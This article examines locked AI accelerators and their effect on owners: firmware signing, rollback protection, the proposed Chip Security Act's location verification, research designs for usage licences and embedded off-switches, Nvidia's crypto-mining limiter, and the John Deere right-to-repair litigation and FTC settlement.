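# Owner control and the right to repair: objections to locked AI accelerators

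## What a locked AI accelerator is and which locks exist or are proposed

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first sold for drawing images in video games. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known chips for data centres. Each accelerator runs firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and manages its memory, power and speed. A locked accelerator has hardware or firmware that stops the owner from doing something the chip could otherwise do. A governance lock is a lock that limits use to enforce a government's rule or an international agreement.

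Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and AI firms that train their own models buy the most accelerators. Universities buy them for research, and resellers buy new and used ones to sell on. Many of these buyers never deal with the chip's designer. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, describes chips passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. A lock fitted at the factory therefore restricts people who have no agreement with the company that fitted it.

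Owners of locked accelerators stand to lose owner control and the right to repair, two ideas that come from older disputes. Owner control is the owner's power to use, alter, repair, lend and sell a device without a third party's permission. The right to repair is the narrower claim, partly written into law, that owners and independent repairers must get the parts, tools and information they need for repair. Farmers pressed this claim against John Deere over tractor software, and phone repairers pressed it against Apple over replacement parts. Either can be restricted without the other. A university might have every manual and spare part for its accelerators but be unable to run a forbidden computation on them, or it might be free to run any computation but depend on the maker to repair a failed board.

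### Locks in use, in bills and in research

Current data-centre GPUs already use signed firmware. The chip runs firmware only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature, which the maker creates with a secret key and the chip checks with the matching public key. This protects the owner by preventing intruders from installing altered firmware, but it also prevents the owner from doing so, since the owner doesn't have the secret key either. Signed firmware enforces the maker's choices rather than a government's, so it is not a governance lock on its own. But most governance locks would depend on it, because an owner who could replace the firmware could remove any restriction written there.

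The measure now before American legislators is location verification, which means checking where a chip is by inspection, by the owner's declaration or by timing the chip's replies to known servers. This is not strictly a governance lock either, since the chip still computes whatever its owner wants after its location has been checked. It is relevant here because it imposes a third party's requirement on a chip after the sale, and because stricter measures could build on it.

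Usage licences and off-switches are research designs. A usage licence is a signed digital permit that lets a chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time, and an off-switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he planned a bill to track exported chips and keep them from starting up without a proper export licence. Nvidia objected that August, saying that its chips do not have "kill switches" that would disable them remotely without the user's consent and that nobody should require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Congress has taken forward only the tracking part of Foster's plan.

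### The smuggling problem

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

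The number of chips smuggled is much less certain. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That figure is a projection. Indictments and investigative journalism provide firmer evidence, but the more than ten smuggling schemes they have exposed set only a minimum. Feldgoise compares the trade to an iceberg because analysts must guess whether half or nine-tenths of it is hidden, and their totals vary widely with that guess. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, treats the diversion of chips to China as beyond dispute and its exact volume as unknown. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tracking and endorsed the Chip Security Act, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion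 of controlled Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025.

The case for tracking does not depend on the largest of these numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but they work poorly for goods that are made outside the United States and may pass through several middlemen, because each sale is a chance to divert them and American officers may never see them. A chip that can report its location would give BIS a lead even when every invoice looks proper.

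### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster among the original cosponsors. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which produces no tally, but Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a vote of 42–0. The official list of actions on the bill, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, records a 42–0 vote by yeas and nays.

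*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within one year of the Act becoming law (180 days in the original bill), the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered product that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern.

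The word "mechanism" suggests circuitry, but the definition is much looser than that. The fullest version of the wording is in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a text of June 2026 drafted for insertion into a larger bill, apparently the House's annual defence bill. Any of these would satisfy it:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has approval to keep the chips;
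- periodic declarations, by an American-headquartered company or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification, in which software or firmware on the chip answers a trusted "landmark" server;
- some other method that shows with significant confidence that the chip has not gone astray.

The ping method uses a chip's reply time to work out the farthest away it could be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

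The Secretary chooses among these methods and may set different ones for different regions and companies. The choice matters to owners because an audit involves a site inspection but leaves the chip unchanged, whereas a ping places a continuing requirement on the chip's software. The declaration may also restrict repair. The bill calls it an "attestation", a word engineers use for a signed record, produced by a chip, of its identity and software. To use this method, a company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The June text adds a qualification about repair "by or under the direct supervision of" that company. This could limit repairs to supervised work, or it could make the company answerable only for repairs that it does or supervises. On the first reading, an independent repairer could not work on the machine without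 the company's supervision. A House working draft of July 2025, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), mentioned control and operation in the same place but did not mention repair or disposal.

The bill covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes gaming cards. The June text does not direct the Secretary to demand physical changes to hardware, and it applies no requirement to chips inside the United States. It would therefore affect a Malaysian cloud company, or a reseller that sells to one, but not an American university that buys accelerators for its own campus.

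This bill requires location verification, but its main requirement would not make a chip slow down, stop or reject a program, even if the chip turned up in the wrong country. The consequences of a failed check are legal. The Commerce Department may require companies to report to BIS when they cannot confirm a chip's location or find signs of tampering, and anyone who breaks the rules faces penalties under export-control law.

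As of early December 2026 the Act is still a bill. Its sponsors want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, carried a news report that the Act would be included in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of the defence bill put forward together. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Negotiators were still at work on 18 November, and Rehman expected a final text in December. None appears to be public yet.

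The wording changed between March and June and could change again. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires it only as far as it agrees with recommendations that the Secretary must send Congress within 210 days of enactment. The June text also makes the report to BIS on failed checks optional, when it had been compulsory. Both changes leave more to the Commerce Department, so the burden on owners will depend heavily on a rule that has not been written yet.

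### Whether tracking would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in a March 2026 letter and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives, who never put anything in writing, reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

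This is one side's memory of private talks, and Foster is a cosponsor who wants the bill to pass. It is also partly compatible with the letter, since Nvidia may be able to do something that other members of the association cannot yet do. Still, the other evidence tends to support Foster's account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting GPUs to use Nvidia's own location software.

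It is unclear how much tracking would achieve for its cost. CSET compared five kinds of method, including video inspections and inventory software, and found only physical inspections and pings good enough at present. Its researchers then simulated more than ten million combinations of assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They judge the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial". They also warn that the debate has neglected significant shortcomings of location verification, which they expect to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs but not to end smuggling. The association's term "untested" is therefore somewhat fair as a description of a worldwide system, but much less so if it means that the technique cannot work.

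### What the bill leaves for later study

The bill allows for stricter locks after further study. Under the June text, the Secretary must assess whether to strengthen the first set of mechanisms within two years of enactment and then every year for three years. The assessment must cover ways to prevent tampering with chips or disabling them, and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". It must also weigh the costs, including lost performance and new security holes. The Secretary may then impose the chosen enhancements within another two years. Rehman counts about four years from enactment to the last possible date and wants the whole timetable shortened.

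The July 2025 working draft, a marked-up copy that mixes old and new language, went further. It lists for study "workload verification methods", which check what computation a chip has been doing, and methods to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. A chip modified this way would be locked in the full sense. The June 2026 list omits both items, although the clause on "any other method" is broad enough to let the Secretary study them.

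The bill's clause protecting owners from such locks is easy to overrate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an early draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. The July 2025 and June 2026 texts are weaker. Under them, nothing in the Act may be read to *direct* the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing lets a device work only in a permitted area). The Secretary therefore could not claim that Congress had ordered an off-switch. It is less clear whether the Secretary could order one as an enhancement. A court might well reject that, because enhancements are supposed to improve mechanisms for detecting diversion and an off-switch detects nothing, but the text does not ban it outright.

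## How a lock takes decisions away from the chip's owner

Governance locks rely on the same kind of signature as signed firmware, so whoever holds the private key decides what the chip accepts. In the designs below, the maker holds the key at some stages and a regulator at others, but the owner never does. Other researchers have sketched chips that let the owner hold a key.

### Checks that chips already make

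The lock begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100 GPU, according to its technical post on the chip. These fuses are microscopic links that store data permanently once blown. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and uses it to issue a certificate for the chip. A customer can then request a signed attestation from the chip and confirm that it is a genuine H100 with the right firmware.

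This check takes little from the owner, and it helps an honest reseller prove that the goods are real. But Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate. The chip would still compute, but a customer who insists on the check, such as a hospital renting GPUs to process patient records, would have to turn it down, so the owner would find it harder to rent out or sell.

The signature check, called secure boot, runs when the chip starts. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper data-centre chips (the H100 is a Hopper chip). Once the firmware has passed, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. Buying a simpler model doesn't avoid the check. When Nvidia ran short of a separate security chip, it sold versions of its older A100 and several other cards without it. These still had secure boot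 and protection against older firmware, according to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*.

Under secure boot, a university laboratory that finds a fault in how its chips manage power can report it to Nvidia and wait for a fix, but can't install its own. The laboratory can still run any program it likes, because secure boot checks only the firmware's signature.

An owner might try to escape a new restriction by reinstalling older firmware, which still has a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this because the chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, in memory that can only count upwards. This improves security, since old releases often contain known holes, but it also means the owner cannot undo an update. For example, according to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use the company's Secure AI features with version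 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware have no supported way back to version 1.7.1 or earlier. The same page lists a fault in version 1.6.0 that can make a GPU drop off its server's internal connection during start-up. A new release can bring new faults, so owners have practical reasons to care which version they run.

### The usage licence and its counter

An owner who leaves the firmware alone can run today's accelerators until they wear out, but a usage licence would end that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any such system into the licence, a meter that measures the chip's work, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the licence is used up.

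The most detailed design that might work on existing chips comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It is a minimal form of offline licensing, so called because the chip needs a licence file but no live connection to the regulator. An owner with chips cut off from the internet could request the files by email. The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, and the process runs as follows:

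1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence. This small file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.
2. The chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records it as used and adds the allowance to the meter. If no valid licence is present, the chip does no computation at all.
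4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The regulator signs licences with its private key, and the chip's maker signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. The owner can't replace that public key without invalidating the maker's signature. The maker could replace it by signing a new release, so the regulator's control depends on the maker's cooperation. Petrie would nevertheless keep makers out of licensing decisions, because a company might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would reduce the damage if someone stole one regulator's key.

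The design needs three hardware features: firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and resists outside changes. Without firmware verification, the owner could install firmware that has no licence check. Without rollback protection, the owner could return to a release from before licensing began. Without secure memory, the owner could erase the record of used licences and reuse them. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has all three features, but could not establish how much of its secure memory is free.

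That last uncertainty matters to owners because, if the chip records each licence by blowing a fuse, it may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses for its whole life. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which last about 6.6 days at the H100's top speed of 1,755 megahertz, as listed in Nvidia's product brief. A chip with 100 spare fuses would run out of room for licences after about 660 days, less than two years. Restarts would shorten this further, because the unused part of a licence disappears whenever the chip loses power. Petrie's remedy is to make each licence larger, but a regulator would then take longer to stop a chip.

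The owner loses control over the chip's use and part of the power to sell or lend it. Each licence is for one chip, and Petrie allows for an application form that asks about the owner, the purpose and the location. Someone who bought a used accelerator could not use it until the regulator approved them as the new owner. Existing owners might have to accept the scheme too. Petrie suggests that if the government could not compel them to install the update, installation could be a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, or of keeping the warranty.

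Owners could reasonably prefer this kind of licence to the alternatives. The regulator learns that a chip is in use but doesn't see what it computes. Petrie expects large companies, which own most accelerators, to automate most of the paperwork. A stolen chip would soon stop working, which protects the owner as well as the regulator. If a licence gave governments enough confidence to relax export controls, some buyers who can't get advanced chips today could buy them under certain conditions.

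### Tamper response

All these checks depend on the owner leaving the hardware alone. Petrie accepts that someone with expensive equipment could physically attack the firmware version, though it would be hard to do this reliably to thousands of chips. Tamper response is meant to make such attacks self-defeating.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with three colleagues, proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on it. If sensors detect an attempt to get in, the system wipes the secret keys, including the one the chip uses to sign attestations. An optional setting also permanently disables the chip by blowing many of its fuses. The sensors and the wiping mechanism are separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

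O'Gara and colleagues list other responses, such as deleting the key that the GPU needs to start, as some commercial devices for storing cryptographic keys already do with their own keys. More violent options include igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip's surface or releasing acid onto the silicon.

The designer decides the response in advance and sensors trigger it, so nobody holds a key at this stage. The sensors can't distinguish a thief from a technician. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that sealed enclosures could obstruct maintenance, and that even rare false alarms would be a problem in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every hundred years, an owner of 10,000 enclosures would have about two a week, and with the fuse-blowing option each one would destroy a chip.

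### Embedded off-switches

Firmware locks are also weak because an attacker who defeats a single check may unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes to fix this by repeating a small check throughout the silicon. Each copy, called a security block, controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as part of an addition or the routing of data. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

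Each block works independently. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser (whichever regulator or group of governments is in charge). The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on.

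Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch" because the chip stops when approval fails to arrive, without needing an order. An order might never reach a smuggled chip that somebody had shielded and kept off the internet.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the roughly 80 billion in an H100. The owner loses more control than in the firmware version. The authoriser's public key is part of the circuit, so not even the maker can change who controls the chip after manufacture. Each licence is valid only for a random number that the block has generated, so the owner can't keep a spare for the next power cut.

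Petrie concedes that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects the methods chip designers use for other components to limit that risk. Petrie also anticipates licences that would permit only approved workloads or particular AI models. An authoriser with that power would decide what the owner can compute, as well as for how long.

No accelerator has either kind of licence yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, lists embedded off-switches as still needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that nobody can retrofit offline licensing to chips that lack certain firmware. This doesn't rule out Petrie's hopes for the H100, which may have what is needed. But Petrie also thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready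 within a year, which was too optimistic.

### When the licence does not arrive

Consider an owner whose chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly an H100's peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% utilisation. If a licence covers 10<sup>21</sup> operations, it lasts

10<sup>21</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

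An owner who kept the chip fully busy would use up the same licence in under 12 days, so better engineering would mean applying for licences more often. A licence counted in clock cycles instead would run out at much the same rate whether the chip was doing useful arithmetic or waiting for data.

If the issuer is late with a new licence, the chip stops on day 29. If every licence came two days late, the owner would lose about 6.5% of the chip's working life, and each delay would waste 2,000 chip-days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. Owners could protect themselves by holding spare licences, but Petrie's 2024 paper treats stockpiling as a form of attack and suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used the old licences before issuing more. A power cut on day 10 would be worse than a short delay, because the owner would lose the remaining 19 days of allowance and need a new licence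 at once.

If the issuer closes, the maker of chips with the firmware version could sign a release that names another regulator or drops the check, provided the maker still exists and is willing. Chips with embedded off-switches would still need the original private key. Petrie recognises that destroying every copy of the authoriser's keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Backups would protect against fire and sabotage, but an owner would still depend on some institution choosing to keep the service running for as long as the hardware lasted.

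An owner may be refused a licence for reasons that have nothing to do with their conduct. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests withholding licences for chips that inspectors find missing, which is easy to defend, but also delaying licences more broadly if some AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. The designers see this emergency power as one of the main attractions, but it means that an owner who has broken no rule can have their machines stopped because of someone else's discovery. Petrie's 2025 paper treats how authorisers make decisions as out of scope. A law could require reasons and deadlines and grant a right of appeal, but the owner would have no working chip until the case ended unless the law also required licences to be renewed during the appeal. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, since many states will not accept that a foreign power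 can switch off their computers.

Some designs would slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. At that rate, the 29 days of work in the example would take almost eight years, so the slowdown would be hardly better for the owner than a full stop.

Commercial licensing is a milder version of such a lock, and its faults show how these systems can fail. Nvidia requires a licence for its software that divides a data-centre GPU among several users. According to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed machine starts at full capability and gets worse over time. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists the eventual limits, which include three frames a second and no access to CUDA, the company's system for general computing on GPUs. Nvidia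 also lists a known fault in version 19 of the software that stops a customer with a valid licence from obtaining it when two computers' clocks differ by more than ten minutes. This often happens because one of them failed to adjust for daylight saving time. Under Petrie's designs, the chip starts with no allowance, so a fault this ordinary could keep it from working at all.

### Lite Hash Rate cards

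Nvidia has already sold GPUs locked against one kind of work. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company offered miners a separate line of cards. In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and had its partners label them "Lite Hash Rate" (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). It did not apply the limit to cards already sold.

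Nvidia's limit on crypto mining was a commercial lock with no government behind it, but it used the same underlying mechanisms as a governance lock. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman on a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the program a computer uses to operate the card). Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, adds that the firmware on the later cards required a minimum driver version, so owners could not use older drivers that lacked the limit.

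TweakTown's writer objected that someone who has paid for a graphics card should be able to use it for anything at full speed. The label partly addresses this complaint, since buyers of the later cards knew what they were getting, but it doesn't help second-hand buyers who never see the box. Smith also saw a benefit to Nvidia beyond helping gamers, since fewer cards in mining would mean fewer used cards competing with new ones when the boom ended.

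Nvidia partly disabled the limit by mistake early on, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that miners could eventually get around most or all of it. Nvidia officially gave owners back the full use of their cards only in October 2022, when it released a driver without the limit. Ethereum had stopped using GPUs for mining a month earlier, so Nvidia had no further reason to restrict the cards. When PC Gamer tested one card on a closely related currency, it mined about 37% faster with the new driver.

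The episode is weak evidence about how well an AI lock would work, because Nvidia was protecting supplies of a consumer product and had far less at stake than an export-control regime would. It is better evidence about side effects. Smith had not seen the limit slow any other program on the RTX 3060, and attributed this to Ethereum's unusual pattern of memory use. AI training would be harder to single out, since it relies on matrix arithmetic that much scientific computing also uses. Petrie's 2024 design avoids this problem by stopping all work, which makes it simpler to build than the mining limit but much less selective.

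### The comparison with digital rights management

Rohlf (2024) finds governance locks "conceptually very similar" in design, enforcement and implementation to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films or e-books outside the terms of sale. In both cases the seller hands over a product with a lock whose key the buyer must never obtain. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that chip security has traditionally protected users from attackers, whereas a governance mechanism has to treat users as possible attackers.

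The comparison with DRM is technically sound, but it doesn't settle whether the locks are justified. DRM protects a publisher's income, while a governance lock is supposed to prevent smuggling or a catastrophe, and people might reasonably accept restrictions for those purposes that they would resent for a film. The chip's owner also stands to lose more, because a refused licence can disable the chip itself, whereas a television still works when the licence for a film is refused.

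Rohlf's main worry is that the locks would fail. If every chip ran the same firmware and it contained one serious flaw, a single cheap attack would work on all of them, and a government with much to gain would pay to find the flaw. Embedded off-switches partly address this because an attacker would have to alter many places on each chip. But 10,000 identical off-switch blocks could share a design error, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on the same chip.

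Advocates of the locks reply that little of this is new. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, finds that much of the necessary functionality is already widespread in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Its examples include iPhones that block unauthorised applications and Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres. CNAS compares operating licences for chips to the product licences that unlock commercial software.

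This answers the objection that the designs need exotic hardware, but it does little to address an owner's worry about control. Google is checking its own machines. Nvidia's confidential computing mode hides a customer's data from the server's owner, but the server's operator switches that mode on and off. The iPhone is the closer precedent because its maker does overrule the owner. CNAS also admits that existing features need hardening, since most of their designers did not plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A governance lock has to withstand such an attacker, who will often be the owner or someone acting with the owner's consent.

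| Mechanism | Who decides | Powers the owner loses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory identity key | Maker | None directly, but a revoked certificate makes the chip harder to rent out or sell | In use |
| Signed firmware | Maker | Altering the firmware or repairing its faults | In use |
| Rollback protection | Maker | Undoing an update | In use |
| Usage licence in firmware | Regulator, through firmware that the maker signs | Use after the licence runs out; sale or loan to anyone without approval | Research design |
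| Embedded off-switches | Authoriser whose public key is in the circuit | The same, and the maker can't restore them | Research design |
| Tamper response | Designer, in advance | Opening, altering or repairing the device; possibly the chip itself | In use in some key-storage devices; research design for AI accelerators |
| Limit on one kind of work (Lite Hash Rate) | Maker | Full-speed use for that work | Introduced in 2021, dropped in 2022 |

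## The John Deere dispute: repair software, emissions locks and the 2026 settlement

Unlike Nvidia, which limited mining, Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere farm machinery, let farmers use its tractors for any work they liked. But it locked the tractors so that many repairs needed software it gave only to its dealers. A group of farms sued over this in 2022. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued with five states in January 2025. Deere agreed to settle with the farmers in April 2026 and with the FTC and the states in July, without admitting wrongdoing in either case.

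Most of these locks served Deere's own business, but one enforced federal limits on diesel pollution, which makes it the closest existing parallel to a governance lock.

### How the tractor lock works

Judge Iain Johnston described the lock, as the governments alleged it, in U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Modern tractors and combine harvesters depend on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each monitor and control particular functions. When something fails, a repair goes roughly like this:

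1. An ECU detects the fault and stores a code for it. The machine may also lose power or stop.
2. A mechanic connects a computer whose software reads the code and runs tests to find the cause.
3. The mechanic fits a new part. If an ECU has to recognise the part, the mechanic must also reprogram the ECU before the machine will accept it.
4. The mechanic clears the code, and the machine goes back to work.

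Dealers had the full version of Service ADVISOR, Deere's software for these jobs. It could run the tests, clear the codes and search Deere's database of known faults. Farmers and independent repairers could get only Customer Service ADVISOR, a weaker version that, according to the governments, neither group considered a reasonable substitute. The complaint called repairs that were impossible without the full version "restricted repairs".

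*Objection to Final Approval of Proposed Settlement*, a court filing by Musharbash, Larsen and Showalter (2026), includes an example from Jared Wilson, who grows corn and soybeans in Missouri. His combine broke down in November 2022. A dealer's technician blamed a sensor and then an ECU, but the fault was a valve in the exhaust system. The dealership had the valve in stock, but Wilson couldn't install it because the ECU needed reprogramming to accept it. During a four-day wait, the soybean pods dried and split open, and Wilson lost nearly $30,000 worth of crops.

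This is Wilson's own account, and the technician's wrong guesses may have caused some of the delay. Even so, it explains why farmers cared so much about software for a part that anyone with a spanner could fit: delay can cost a farm far more than an expensive repair.

### The monopoly claim

Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, the governments had to show that Deere held monopoly power in some market and had gained or kept it by improper means rather than by making a better product. They argued that repair tools and restricted repairs for Deere machines formed markets of their own.

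Deere could have market power over repairs even if farmers who find them too expensive can buy another brand. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak faced strong competition in photocopiers but restricted the parts that independent repair firms needed. The Supreme Court held that weak power over the original product does not automatically rule out power over its repair. Johnston's ruling describes two ways to show such power. Either the maker changes its repair policy after customers have bought the product, or customers cannot work out at the time of purchase what the product will cost over its whole life. A buyer who can't foresee the repair bills can't avoid them by choosing a different brand, and someone who has already spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on a combine can't easily switch.

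The governments relied on the second way, alleging that farmers could not calculate lifetime costs and that Deere withheld its information about them. Deere replied that buyers had known what they were getting because, as the governments' own complaint said, the restrictions had existed for decades. Johnston took this point seriously but did not think it settled the matter. A farmer might know about the restrictions without knowing how often a repair would need the dealers' software, how far away the nearest dealer would be or how much extra Deere's parts would cost.

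Johnston also doubted whether *Kodak* was the right test. In that case, Kodak was assumed to lack power in the market for its machines, but the farmers alleged that Deere had about 55% of the market for large tractors and 63% of the market for combines. This doubt helps the plaintiffs more than Deere. If a maker dominates the market for the machines, buyers have fewer other brands to switch to, so it matters less whether they knew about the repair restrictions.

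Deere's other main defence was that its dealers, which are separate businesses, repair its tractors. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reports Deere's argument that it could not monopolise a service it did not directly provide. Johnston answered that the question was whether Deere could control prices or keep competitors out. Deere alone decided who received the full software, so dealers had 100% of the restricted repairs, according to the complaint. Deere profited by selling spare parts, since dealers used almost only Deere parts, while farmers and independent repairers often bought cheaper brands. According to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, the complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the repair restrictions as a way to increase parts sales.

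On 9 June 2025, Johnston let the case proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the complaint's allegations are true, and Johnston warned that the governments would probably need to sharpen their theories and would have to produce evidence. The case settled before trial, so no court has decided that Deere broke the law by withholding its software, and another manufacturer could still contest the theory from the beginning.

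### What the FTC order requires

The parties filed their agreed terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois on 8 July 2026 as a *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). FTC officials noted that such an order has the force of law only once the judge signs it, and the FTC case page still listed the case as pending in late July. It is unclear whether Judge Johnston has signed it since. Deere promised to comply in the meantime. The order would last ten years from the date it is signed.

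Its central rule is parity. Deere must offer every owner and independent repairer in the United States repair resources equivalent to those it gives its dealers. Appendix A lists 27 capabilities, and these bear most directly on locks:

- disabling and resetting any electronic lock, immobiliser or security function, where this is necessary for diagnosis, maintenance or repair;
- replacing ECUs, including future models;
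- programming ECUs and reinstalling their software;
- restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown, in connection with a repair;
- diagnosing and reprogramming machines offline.

Most of these were due on the day of the order, but Deere has until the end of 2026 to provide the offline mode and some other items. Certain repairs to engines from one supplier, which the public text calls "Company A", also need that supplier's approval. Deere must make reasonable best efforts to get it, but the order doesn't bind the supplier.

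Deere must offer everything on "fair and reasonable terms". The order lists seven factors for judging those terms, including what dealers pay, what the tool costs Deere to supply and what owners and repairers can afford. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the requirement is meant to stop Deere from charging unaffordable prices for the tools. The order doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a farmer who thinks a price is too high can't calculate whether it violates the order.

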